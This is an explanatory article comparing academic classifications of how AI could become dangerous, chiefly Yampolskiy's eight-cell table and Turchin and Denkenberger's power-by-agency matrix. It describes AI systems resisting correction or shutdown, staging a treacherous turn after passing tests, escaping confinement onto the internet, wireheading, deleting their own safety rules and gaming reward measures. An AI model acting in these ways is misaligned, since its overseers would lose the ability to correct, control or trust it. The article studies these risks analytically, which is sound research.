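# Academic classifications of the ways AI could become dangerous, 2015 to 2018

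## What was being classified, and by whom

Academic classifications of dangerous AI list and group the ways an artificial intelligence system could come to threaten people. The main examples are three papers from 2015 to 2018. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted cases by what made a system dangerous and by whether this happened before or after its release. He posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv. It appeared again, as *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence*, among the papers of a workshop on AI, ethics and society that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held in Phoenix in February 2016.

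Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank. Their paper, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), presents a diagram of the failures that would have to coincide before a machine far cleverer than people could cause a global catastrophe. The *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* had accepted it by April 2016, and the printed version is dated 2017. The last paper, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018), classifies risks by the combination of how powerful the AI is and who causes the catastrophe. The journal *AI & Society* published it online in May 2018 and in print in 2020.

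All three classifications sort pathways, meaning the sequences of causes that make a system dangerous, rather than the harm it then does. Suppose a hospital's scheduling software starts to cancel urgent operations. It may have a bug, or an intruder may have altered it. The patients suffer the same harm either way, but the hospital would need better programming in the first case and better security in the second.

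### What counts as a dangerous AI

Yampolskiy borrows his starting point from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom defined an "artificial intelligence hazard" as a computer-related risk in which the threat comes mainly from "the cognitive sophistication of the program" rather than from the particular actuators (motors, weapons and other means of acting on the world) that the program controls at the outset. He called a risk that comes mainly from the physical equipment a "robot hazard", and his example was an autonomous vehicle armed with missiles that it can launch on its own initiative.

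The restriction to the outset matters because a program could gain physical means later. Bostrom imagined a very intelligent program that could only exchange text with human gatekeepers. It might persuade them to let it out, or hack its way out, and then get people to do its bidding or take over robotic equipment. On this view, the lack of a body would not keep a clever enough program harmless for long, and Bostrom accepted the implication that an AI would need to be very advanced before it posed any significant threat of this kind. The definition was a side remark in a paper about the risks of spreading information. Bostrom declined to include the risks from intelligent machines in his own category of information system hazards because he thought they were too varied for the grouping to be illuminating.

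None of the three papers keeps strictly to the definition, and they do not all have the same subject. Yampolskiy covers the most, counting military drones as dangerous AI and technological unemployment as a mild case of it. Turchin and Denkenberger include only catastrophes that cause human extinction or end civilization. This leaves out unemployment and accidents with self-driving cars, but includes computer viruses with modest intelligence if the damage could spread across the globe. Barrett and Baum consider only a superintelligent AI that seizes control from humanity. They also assume, without endorsing the assumption, that losing control to such a machine is not in itself a catastrophe. So a danger that appears in one paper may be missing from another because it falls outside that paper's subject, rather than because it was overlooked.

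### The vocabulary

The papers share a set of terms, most of which describe stages in how an AI grows. Narrow AI is capable in one or a few domains, such as chess or arithmetic, and does not improve itself. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrast it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including ones new to it. A superintelligence would be far better than people at practically everything.

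Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone's *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023) traces the supposed route from general intelligence to superintelligence back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Its successors would be better designers still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later writers call this process recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. A seed AI is an AI just capable enough to begin this process.

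Takeoff is an AI's rise from about human level to far beyond it. A hard takeoff is fast, taking days or weeks by an estimate that Turchin and Denkenberger cite, while a soft takeoff is slow. The difference matters because people could correct a machine's behaviour during a soft takeoff but would hardly have time to intervene in a hard one. Turchin and Denkenberger add their own term, young AI, for a system slightly above human level that is already improving itself but that people could still stop.

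A powerful AI is not necessarily dangerous. The writers mostly fear misalignment, a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or humanity want it to pursue. Bostrom's example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It converts the Earth into a paperclip factory and resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it would then make fewer paperclips. It does this without hating people, and Sotala and Yampolskiy stress that indifference to human survival could be enough to make an AI dangerous. Alignment also depends on whose values are meant. Burden and colleagues allow that these may be the values of a person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so an AI can do what its owner wants and still endanger everyone else.

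Bostrom also introduced the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when an AI that has behaved well while weak acts against its makers. If this can happen, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety, because a misaligned AI that understood its position would pass them too. To succeed on the largest scale, the AI would need a "decisive strategic advantage", which is a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. It might then become a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the top of the world order.

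A smaller group of terms describes causes. Pre-deployment and post-deployment mean before and after a system is put into use, though Yampolskiy relies on the distinction without ever defining deployment. He separates external causes, which lie in people or the system's surroundings, from internal causes, which are changes the system makes to itself. Barrett and Baum use a fault tree, a diagram that engineers have long applied to nuclear power plants. It shows an unwanted event at the top and the failures that could produce it below. An AND joins failures that must all occur, and an OR joins failures any one of which is enough. For example, a house burns down if a fire starts AND nobody puts it out, and a fire starts if a candle falls over OR a wire overheats. Structural risk is danger that arises from incentives or from the interaction of many actors, with no single culprit or mistake. The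 usual example is an arms race, in which each side may act sensibly from its own point of view, but all of them end up less safe.

### The singularitarian community

Much of this vocabulary came from people outside universities or only partly attached to them. The singularitarian community consisted of writers who, from about 2000, expected machine intelligence to surpass ours and discussed the prospect on mailing lists and later on blogs. Their name comes from the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. The mathematician John von Neumann used the word in this sense in the 1950s, and the novelist Vernor Vinge popularized it in a 1993 essay.

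The central figure was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. In April 1999, he announced his Singularitarian mailing list as an offshoot of the Extropians list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. Some of them had complained that the Extropians list gave too little room to what one should do now. A second list, SL4, carried its first message on 6 February 2000, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale of how startling an idea about the future is. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a former member recalls that members spent much of their energy debating whether general AI would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky argued that it would be dangerous, and eventually convinced the former member, though not everyone.

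On 27 July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission was to build a self-improving "Friendly" AI. Its staff later turned from hastening such a machine to studying how it might go wrong, though Burden and colleagues could not establish exactly when. An early sign of this worry was the AI-box experiment, a role-play in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Timelines records three sessions between 2002 and 2005, and the gatekeeper agreed to release the AI in each. The game resembles Bostrom's later example of a text-only prisoner, though three conversations between people are weak evidence about what a machine could do.

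In February 2009 Yudkowsky started the community blog LessWrong, with his earlier essays as its first material. Some of the first users came from SL4, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*. On 30 January 2013 the institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had just sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, to the unrelated Singularity University, and MIRI (2013) explained that the two organisations wanted to avoid confusion. MIRI also mentioned that some researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a narrow or partisan-sounding name, and that its priorities had shifted toward technical research.

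This community overlapped with academia. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and, according to a mailing-list post, *everything-list and the Singularity*, was also on the Singularity Institute's advisory board. Kaj Sotala was at MIRI when he and Yampolskiy wrote their survey. Yampolskiy's taxonomy cites a map of AI failures that Alexey Turchin had posted on LessWrong in July 2015.

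### What changed in 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and gathered the arguments of the previous decade in one place. Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and Burden and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed to the growth in research and funding that followed. Also in 2014, a group including the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

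The new institute held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with no press and a rule against repeating what anyone said. The organizing committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", with talks by Bostrom and Musk and a panel that included Vinge and Yudkowsky. Leading AI researchers were now hearing ideas from the mailing lists. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* welcomed the event as a sign that concern about AI risk was "going mainstream".

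The institute had issued an open letter calling for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial. Within days Musk, impressed by its signatories, gave $10 million for a grants programme, which CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, announced on 15 January. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to share about $7 million from Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*.

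Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Seth Baum*, lists one of the smaller awards, a recommended grant of $100,000 for a project called "Evaluation of Safe Development Pathways for Artificial Superintelligence". Baum led the project, and his announcement, *FLI Artificial Superintelligence Project*, names Barrett and Yampolskiy as the rest of the team. The grant partly funded Yampolskiy's taxonomy, and FLI also partly funded Barrett and Baum's model. Turchin and Denkenberger had no outside money, but they had ties to the other researchers. Denkenberger had a post at GCRI, Yampolskiy thanked Turchin for comments on a draft, and Turchin and Denkenberger thanked Yampolskiy and Baum. Agreement among the three papers is therefore weaker support for a claim than agreement among papers by unconnected researchers would be.

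### Four tests of a classification

A classification, or taxonomy, is a set of categories meant to cover every case of a subject, ideally with each case in only one category. One can judge it by whether its definitions settle where a case belongs, whether any categories overlap, whether any cases fit no category, and whether different people sort the same cases the same way.

A scheme can do well on some of these and badly on others. Clerks in a lost-property office might shelve items by the weekday they arrived, Monday to Friday. The categories are clear, no item belongs to two of them, and any two clerks who read the same ticket will agree, but an umbrella that arrives on a Saturday has no shelf. If the clerks switch to clothing, valuables and everything else, every item has a shelf, but a fur coat belongs on two. The manager could order that coats always go with clothing. The clerks would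 then agree about coats, but the categories would overlap as much as before.

Where Yampolskiy's scheme and Turchin and Denkenberger's separate deliberate harm from error, people using them have to judge intent. Even if the definitions are perfectly clear and every case fits exactly one category, two people may disagree because neither can see what someone else had in mind. Two clerks sorting lost property would have the same difficulty deciding whether a worn glove was left behind on purpose or by accident.

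A scheme can pass all four tests and still not be useful. Shelving items by weight would pass, but it would not help anyone find a particular item. Turchin and Denkenberger hope for "exhaustive taxonomies", and so set themselves the test of gaps. They defend their headings on practical grounds: the AI's power indicates how much time there is to prepare, and the agent's identity indicates whom preventive measures should target. The test of overlap also needs some care with Barrett and Baum. A fault tree is meant to show several failures contributing to one disaster, so it is not a defect if the same catastrophe appears under more than one branch.

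## Yampolskiy's scheme: cause and timing

Yampolskiy built his 2015 paper around the question "How did AI become hazardous?" because he thought that nobody could properly handle a dangerous system without knowing how it got that way. He allows that a machine could become self-aware, rebel against humanity and decide to destroy it, as they often do in films and novels, but calls this "probably the least likely path" to a dangerous AI.

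In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) named the more likely causes of dangerous AI: deliberate acts by "not-so-ethical people", side effects of poor design, and miscellaneous effects of a system's surroundings. The 2015 scheme includes these three causes and a fourth, the AI itself. (The second author, listed as "M. S. Spellchecker" at Microsoft, is presumably a joke.)

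### The table of eight cells

Yampolskiy divides external causes into deliberate actions ("on purpose"), side effects of poor design ("by mistake") and miscellaneous cases related to the surroundings ("environment"). Internal causes, the changes a system makes to itself, all fall under "independently". Each of the four causes can operate before or after deployment, which gives eight cells, lettered a to h. The letters and headings below are his, and the examples come from his discussion of each cell.

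| Timing | External: on purpose | External: by mistake | External: environment | Internal: independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | a. An insider sabotages the code | c. Designers give the AI misaligned goals | e. An AI arrives in a signal from space | g. A seed AI outgrows its built-in rules |
| Post-deployment | b. A hacker reverses the AI's goal | d. The AI mishears a command | f. A cosmic ray flips a bit | h. The AI strips out its own friendliness |

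The table has eight cells because it crosses four categories of cause with two of timing. It does not combine three independent yes-or-no questions about whether the cause was external, whether anyone intended the result, and whether the system was already in use. Intent divides only the external causes, which are classed as purpose, mistake or environment. An AI that alters itself deliberately therefore shares a column with one that does so inadvertently. To separate them, Yampolskiy would have needed five columns and ten cells.

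### People who mean harm

The clearest examples in cell a (on purpose, before deployment) are weapons such as robot soldiers, drones and software for breaking into networks. Military drones at the time left the decision to kill to a person, but Yampolskiy warns that this limitation was logistical rather than technical, so armies could remove it at any time. He also asserts, without giving a source, that militaries fund most AI researchers. Criminals might build an AI to trade on inside information or run an illegal market, hoping it would shield them from legal responsibility. A small precedent was a shopping program that, according to a January 2015 news headline, Swiss authorities had "arrested" for buying drugs and a fake passport.

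People other than the designers could also make a system dangerous. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the necessary access could sabotage a harmless project. Hackers could alter the code during development, and anyone who controlled the training data could teach the system something unsafe.

Cell b, on purpose after deployment, covers safe AI that somebody corrupts. The simplest method is to lie to it or order it to do something harmful. Yampolskiy expected companies to sell general-purpose AI to which the buyer would "just add goals", which would make such orders easy to give. A hacker could do more damage by changing the fitness function, the formula the system uses to score possible outcomes. For example, a medical AI might be built to maximise −N, where N is the number of cancer cases, so that it tries to make N as small as possible. If a hacker deleted the minus sign, the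 AI would use the same capabilities to cause as many cases as it could.

Other examples in this cell treat the AI more like a human victim. Someone might blackmail an AI that cared about its own survival or about a particular person, or infect it with a harmful idea, as a cult does to its recruits. Yampolskiy also imagines hackers or machine-rights campaigners helping an unsafe AI escape from a laboratory, where its makers kept it for testing and never intended to deploy it. He classifies this as post-deployment, so deployment here must mean something like reaching the outside world by any route. The AI was already unsafe, and the escape changed only what it could reach.

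### People who make mistakes

Cell c covers mistakes made before deployment, which Yampolskiy calls probably the most talked about source of trouble with future AI. Programmers may leave bugs in the code, give one part of the fitness function too much weight, or set goals that take no account of human safety. His paper has few real examples, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker supply some. In these, a system learns something that merely tends to go along with what its designers wanted it to learn. One program repeatedly touched a soccer ball because it got credit for possession. Another paused a game to avoid losing. Each had found an easy way to do well by the measure its designers had chosen, so neither had malfunctioned.

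The rest of the cell is more speculative. Someone might base an AI on a computer copy of an unvetted person's brain, giving a much more powerful system ordinary human greed and envy. Researchers who teach machines to respond emotionally might make them less rational. The last mistake is failing to make an AI that cooperates when its maintainers try to repair a design error they discover after release. Yampolskiy expects the AI to protect itself against modification or shutdown unless its designers have explicitly made it friendly, stable while it improves itself, and "corrigible", meaning willing to accept correction. An AI that resisted in this way would also stop people from fixing the other mistakes.

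Cell d covers AI that becomes dangerous by mistake after deployment. The system may misunderstand what people tell it. Yampolskiy cites an old joke from speech research, in which "recognize speech using common sense" comes out as "wreck a nice beach you sing calm incense". An interface that read the user's thoughts might act on a nightmare. The AI could also correctly understand a badly considered order and carry it out.

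In several of the other examples, an AI takes its task too far. It might recheck its work endlessly or build vast infrastructure for a trivial purpose. An AI lawyer might find dangerous loopholes, and an AI told to protect humanity might act like an overly strict parent and leave people no freedom. Yampolskiy extends the worry to "Tool AI", a system that only answers questions in its own field and so looks harmless. More computing power would improve its answers, so it might try to get that power regardless of the consequences. He also mentions a predicted drive for self-preservation, which could lead an AI to kill people who threatened it.

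Much of this does not fit the headings. Yampolskiy defines mistakes as side effects of poor design, but a careless order is the user's error. The timing is also unclear. He introduces the two stages as the times when a system can acquire its undesirable properties, yet cell d opens with bugs and misaligned goals that a system "may still contain" after release, which means it acquired them earlier. Suppose a programmer introduces a bug into the hospital scheduling program in March, the hospital installs the software in June, and it first cancels an urgent operation in September. The case belongs in c if the date of the error counts and in d if the date of the harm counts, and the paper supports both readings.

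### Accidents of the surroundings

Cell e, environment before deployment, covers AI that people obtain complete from an unknown source. Yampolskiy thinks this could happen, although he expects most advanced AI to be designed or evolved. His main example is a signal picked up in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which might contain a program with no concern for humans. Other possible sources are copies of animal minds, code hidden in inactive DNA that some future software might run, and a Levin search, which systematically tries possible programs and gives the shortest ones the most running time.

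In all these cases, nobody designed the mind that appears. But someone still has to run the search, or load the alien program onto a computer and start it, and one could reasonably call that a mistake. Yampolskiy gives the unknown origin priority over the human decision without saying why.

Cell f, environment after deployment, has only one kind of example. Manufacturing defects and cosmic rays occasionally flip a single bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. If one bit recorded whether an AI was friendly, flipping it would make the AI unfriendly. Yampolskiy concedes that this is very unlikely but argues that engineers should deal with it because the probability is not zero. That standard would require them to deal with almost every conceivable risk. If an AI's safety did depend on one unprotected bit, the design would matter more than the cosmic ray, and the case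 would be closer to cell c.

Even so, the scheme is most useful for distinguishing cells b, c and f. A hacker can reverse the sign in the cancer program, a tired programmer can type the wrong sign, and a cosmic ray can flip the bit that stores it. Patients could not tell these causes apart, but the hospital would want tighter access controls for the first, code review for the second, and error-correcting memory for the third.

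### An AI that changes itself

Cell g covers AI that becomes dangerous independently before deployment, through recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy considers growing a seed AI one of the most likely ways to create a superintelligence. As the system rewrites itself, it might become self-aware, emotional or independent, and then be less likely to follow its built-in rules and more likely to pursue its own goals. It would probably also need more and more resources, and taking them could harm all life on Earth even if the AI had no malice.

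This is hard to reconcile with the claim at the start of the paper. A machine that becomes self-aware and throws off its rules is very close to the machine in the films, and here it emerges from a process that Yampolskiy thinks likely. Both claims could be true if most self-improving systems never developed such traits, or developed them without wanting to destroy anyone, but he does not argue for either possibility or estimate any probabilities. Taken literally, "least likely" would also make rebellion less likely than an AI from outer space or a dangerous error caused by a cosmic ray, which he probably did not mean. The remark makes more sense as a warning to readers who were so focused on film scenarios that they overlooked saboteurs and bugs.

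Cell h is labelled "independently after deployment", but Yampolskiy defines its timing differently from that of the other cells. He admits that the line between pre-deployment and post-deployment is "very blurry" for an AI that improves itself, so for this cell he distinguishes between before and after the AI reaches superhuman capability. Cell h therefore concerns systems more intelligent than people, whether or not anyone has released them, while cells b, d and f concern systems in use.

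One danger in cell h is wireheading, in which an AI stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. Another is that the AI removes its own safeguards. An advanced system would compare its internal model with the real world and correct whatever did not match. A friendliness rule added by its makers would not match anything in the world, so the AI might treat the rule as a cognitive bias and delete it.

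That argument has a gap, because a rule against harming people is not a belief about the world. No observation could show the rule to be false, so an AI could correct all its beliefs without changing the rule. The conclusion is more plausible if the rule restrains an AI that has a different goal, because deleting the rule would then help the AI achieve that goal. That reading would also explain why the AI in cell c resists modification while the AI in cell h modifies itself, since both would be protecting their underlying goals.

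In the remaining examples in h, an AI might develop emotions and rob the rich to help the poor, or its internal modules might conflict over different sub-goals. Several AIs that were safe on their own might be dangerous as a group. IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, had already learned to swear from bad data, which Yampolskiy counts as a mild form of antisocial behaviour. An AI might also pass every test for years and then carry out a treacherous turn.

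Many of these do not involve self-modification, which is how he defines an internal cause. Watson learned from material that people had written. A group of AIs can do harm through their interactions without any of them changing, and an AI that is biding its time does not have to modify itself. The single column also hides a difference that matters for preventing harm. An AI that makes a bad decision by accident may make the same one in testing, where people can catch it, while an AI planning a treacherous turn would behave well until the tests were over.

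Later versions of the table dealt with these problems differently. Aliman and colleagues (2020), a group that included Yampolskiy, adapted it for two types of risk. For the second type, they split the internal causes into "on purpose" and "by mistake", and called these subcategories novel. In his slides for a later webinar, *人工智能领域的安全、防御与未来* (roughly, "Safety, Defence and the Future in AI"), Yampolskiy (2023) returned to the original lettered cells, with the single heading "independently", and summarised g and h together as a runaway self-improvement process. This summary omits the timing distinction between g and h, which the original paper had found blurry.

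### How much the cells overlap

Yampolskiy admits that the categories blur in places other than cell h. He says at the outset that the situation is "not so clear-cut", because problems can enter a system both before and after deployment. In his conclusion he adds that most of the problems he reports could fit several categories, and that he put each one where it was most likely to occur.

Because of that last rule, the definitions alone often do not decide where a problem goes. Yampolskiy placed problems by judging what was likely, without figures. Bad training data, for example, appears in cell a when someone supplies it deliberately and in cell h when Watson learns to swear. If careless engineers had collected it, it would fit naturally in cell c. An AI's drive to acquire resources is in cell d when a question-answering tool seeks more computing power and in cell g when a seed AI does.

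Yampolskiy describes the paper as "essentially a classified list" of ways in which an AI could become a problem. An engineer can use the list to look for dangers to guard against even if some appear twice, but the overlap would be a problem for someone counting how many incidents came from malice and how many from error, because the totals would depend on how they classified the doubtful cases.

In the 2016 workshop version, Yampolskiy adds a sentence about another doubtful boundary, writing that it becomes an important research problem to distinguish a "malevolent AI" from a merely somewhat more effective weapon. People living under a new military drone might call it malevolent AI, even though the general who ordered it would call it a better weapon.

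### An AI that works as intended

An example in cell c shows this disagreement. Yampolskiy imagines that the Islamic State correctly designs and builds an AI to enforce Sharia law, and the West may consider the AI malevolent. The West then correctly builds an AI to enforce liberal democracy, and the Islamic State may consider that one malevolent. He classifies both AIs under mistakes made before deployment.

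The mistake is hard to identify, because the designers got the system they wanted. Yampolskiy himself stipulates that the design is correct, so the danger cannot be a side effect of poor design. Neither the environment nor self-modification is the cause. Cell a seems to fit better, since the makers acted on purpose. But they did not intend to make anything they considered evil, and a reader who takes "on purpose" to mean a purpose to do harm will hesitate to put the system there. However, Yampolskiy puts military drones in cell a, and they also do what their makers intend.

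The table classifies systems by how they became dangerous, so it has no place for disagreement about whether a system is dangerous at all, as in this case. Yampolskiy acknowledges such disagreement in the paper's conclusion, where he notes that one community may consider a system safe while another considers it dangerous or illegal.

Yampolskiy later handled a similar case differently. In *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, Scott and Yampolskiy (2019) extended his earlier work and replaced the contrast between purpose and mistake with four grades of human intent. A failure is accidental if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it, negligent if somebody could have but did not, intentional if someone caused it deliberately but without malice, and malicious if someone meant to do harm. One of their examples is Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen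 Square massacre on social media. They say the software has exactly its intended effect, but they count it as a failure because many Western observers would consider that effect harmful, and they grade it intentional. Under this scheme, the two enforcement AIs would no longer be mistakes. Whether something counts as a failure still depends on the observer's values, but Scott and Yampolskiy at least say whose values they are using.

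Scott and Yampolskiy also replaced the original two timing stages with six: concept, design, development, testing, operation and decommissioning. They classify a failure by the stage at which the fault entered, so the hospital's bug is dated to March. A failure can also have more than one stage. They trace the overdoses from the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to design, development and operation together, whereas in the 2015 table they would have had to choose a single cell.

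The revision also omits some things that the earlier scheme covered. Scott and Yampolskiy leave out hardware faults, so the cosmic ray example no longer has a place. They also grade only human intent, not an AI's own purposes. They classify the failure in the *Terminator* films, in which a self-aware AI attempts to destroy humanity, as negligent and intentional, but both words refer to the people rather than the AI.

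### What others did with the table

Some of the scheme's first users had more immediate concerns than superintelligence. Otjacques (2017), in *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions*, asked what companies should disclose about the decisions they leave to algorithms. Otjacques wrote the paper for a certificate in business ethics at the Louvain School of Management in Belgium, and it appeared online in 2019. It argued that the table would still make sense with "machine learning" in place of "AI", and went through all eight cells on that basis.

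The change worked well in the left half of the table. Otjacques's example for cell b was an experiment in which Evtimov and colleagues put stickers on road signs to fool an image classifier. In one simulated attack, the classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign under every test condition. This is quite close to Yampolskiy's idea of purposefully giving a system incorrect information, except that the attackers didn't have to alter the software. For cell d, Otjacques added badly designed user interfaces, through which a system that keeps learning from its users may learn the wrong things. A company could look for both problems in its own products.

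Otjacques had much less to work with in the other half. He knew of no actual case for cell e and called its contents "more futuristic". Yampolskiy had meant a complete AI from an unknown source, but Otjacques wrote of alien signals or DNA code as data for a learning system. For cell f, he imagined a storage error that inverts the sign of a number, giving a physical cause to a fault that Yampolskiy had blamed on hackers. For cell h, he wrote that research had shown addiction and self-delusion could be observed in artificial agents, whereas Yampolskiy had only predicted that AI agents were likely to fall victim to them.

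Carlson (2019), in *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology*, was more ambitious, proposing to treat each pathway to danger as a theorem and to find axioms that would rule it out or make it less likely. The eleven axioms are in effect safeguards, including licences for access to the technology, secure identity checks, and an audit trail of the components an AI has used. Most depend on a distributed ledger, or blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly so that none of them can secretly alter it.

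For example, Carlson prescribes the identity check against a saboteur who gets in by pretending to be someone else. That check would not stop an authorized programmer, so for insiders Carlson prescribes nine other safeguards, including the audit trail and ethical rules stored in the ledger, where nobody can change them. Carlson found that the same safeguards kept coming up across the pathways. The overlap between categories was useful, because a danger that appeared under two headings had two chances of being noticed.

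Several pathways remain unsolved. Carlson accepts that there is sometimes no solution to AI designed for crime or war, for instance if the people designing it already have the means. There is "no guaranteed solution" to machines replacing human workers, and the safeguards alone do not seem to deal with a singleton. Although Carlson refers to theorems, "ensuring" safety in this paper means making each danger as improbable as possible. The result is closer to a security checklist than to a proof, and one could draw up much the same checklist without the table. Carlson takes individual dangers from Yampolskiy, mixes them with dangers from Turchin's map of AI failures, and drops the division into pre-deployment and post-deployment.

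Carlson also hoped that the eleven safeguards would be sufficient, which is possible only if the list of dangers is complete. Carlson credits Yampolskiy with concluding that a formal proof of a taxonomy's completeness is important, but neither the 2015 preprint nor the University of Louisville's copy of the workshop paper contains that remark. The column headings leave few gaps, because every cause is either internal or external and most of what is left over fits under "miscellaneous". But Carlson worked from the examples inside the cells, which Yampolskiy presented only as "a number of circumstances" that might lead to a dangerous AI.

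## Turchin and Denkenberger's scheme: power and agency

Turchin and Denkenberger's matrix crosses eight levels of AI power with ten kinds of agency, meaning who or what brings about the catastrophe. They describe Yampolskiy's table as a similar matrix with "lower resolution". It has eight cells, compared with eighty in theirs.

Turchin and Denkenberger complained that public debate had settled on two dangers, robots taking people's jobs and the paperclip maximizer, and ignored most of the risks in between. They called some of the missing risks "orphaned" because researchers had once described them but no longer discussed them, perhaps because other risks were more fashionable or because rival groups had fallen out. They wanted to present all the plausible scenarios together and left estimating the probability of each to later work.

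### What counts as a catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger count only human extinction and the end of civilization, so they leave out some outcomes that other writers consider just as bad or worse. These include suffering risks, or s-risks, which are futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale, such as an AI that tortures people forever, and mind crime, which is pain felt by simulated minds inside a computer. Turchin and Denkenberger also exclude the distortion of human values, the death of alien civilizations, and events that would damage humanity's long-term potential without destroying it.

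Turchin and Denkenberger do not keep strictly to these limits. One of their scenarios is an AI that its makers program to torture people, which is an s-risk. In another, a well-meaning AI looks after people so thoroughly that they live like pets, which could happen without anyone dying. Unemployment is on the list of exclusions but also has a cell in the table, because they exclude only unemployment itself, not what it might lead to. People whose work had lost its value might lose their sense of worth and, with a basic income and nothing to do, turn to addictive entertainment designed by AI. They would have fewer children, and in about a century humans could be in the position of an endangered species.

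### Eight levels of power

The lowest level is the narrow AI of 2018, which could play games and drive cars. The next level is "robotic brains", narrow systems that have some command of language and control vehicles, military drones or household robots.

The table divides young AI into four levels. The first is human-level AI, and the second is the treacherous turn. The third is a "jailed" AI, which has turned against its makers but is still under their control. The fourth is a "hidden" AI, which has escaped onto the internet but cannot yet take over the Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that an AI might skip some of these levels. Mature AI has two levels, the singleton and a "galactic" AI that has spread far into space.

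In this sequence, power can mean either intelligence or what the AI is able to reach. A human-level AI is more intelligent than a game-playing program, whereas a hidden AI can reach more than a jailed one but may be no more intelligent. The treacherous turn is an event rather than a level of power. Human-level AI is also hard to place, because Turchin and Denkenberger define young AI as already improving itself, but in their chapter on narrow AI they discuss a human-level AI that never does.

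The dates matter because the level is supposed to show how long people have to prepare. Turchin and Denkenberger took most of theirs from a 2017 survey of AI researchers. It put the chance of human-level AI by 2061 at 50 per cent, though about a tenth of the researchers expected it as early as 2023. The table puts the singleton at 2100. These dates now look late. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI systems in 2027 that a company would choose over the best human researchers working without AI, if nobody deliberately slows progress. The order of the levels could still be right, but a reader who used the table to plan defences would have allowed decades too much time.

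Turchin and Denkenberger roughly estimate that the danger will peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AIs gain global power, and decline after that.

### Ten kinds of agency

The other axis began with a distinction between two kinds of dangerous people. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, pointed out that a powerful technology needs a suitable agent to cause an existential catastrophe, and that the agent may cause one "through error or terror". *Introducing the Subfield of Agential Riskology*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), credits that distinction to the astronomer Martin Rees and others. It adds that a world of perfectly moral beings might survive many dangerous technologies, while a warlike one could destroy itself with a single invention.

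Turchin and Denkenberger use both categories, human error and human terror. Human error covers mistakes by programmers and operators. Their example is the safety driver who was not watching the road when an Uber self-driving car had a fatal accident. Human terror covers hackers, states that build AI weapons, and members of doomsday cults.

Turchin and Denkenberger add people who take risks "rationally", such as the owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety. "Rationally" is in quotation marks because these people consider only their own risk and forget how many others are taking the same one. If a hundred companies each run an independent experiment with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, each may find the odds acceptable, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

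The remaining columns cover the AI's own part in the catastrophe. One is for its errors and bugs. Three concern how an AI relates to people: its goals may conflict with human values, it may misinterpret those values, or it may faithfully serve malevolent people. Another is for harm from interactions among many agents. The columns also include tool AIs and question-answering "oracle" AIs, which have no aims of their own but might recommend something that only appears to be good.

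The last column covers cases where AI does not exist when people need it, or exists but does nothing. Turchin and Denkenberger think a superintelligent AI is humanity's best chance of controlling advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology. If fear of AI delayed it for decades, thousands of people might gain access to dangerous biotechnology with nothing capable of restraining them all. The column is useful, although a lack of AI is an odd thing to count as a risk from AI, because it puts the harm a ban on AI could do in the same table as the dangers the ban would prevent.

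Turchin and Denkenberger intend each kind of agency to identify a group to watch. For a misaligned AI, they would blame the safety researchers, or the company that failed to employ any. For harm from many agents, they recommend society-wide measures, because regulating any one agent would not help.

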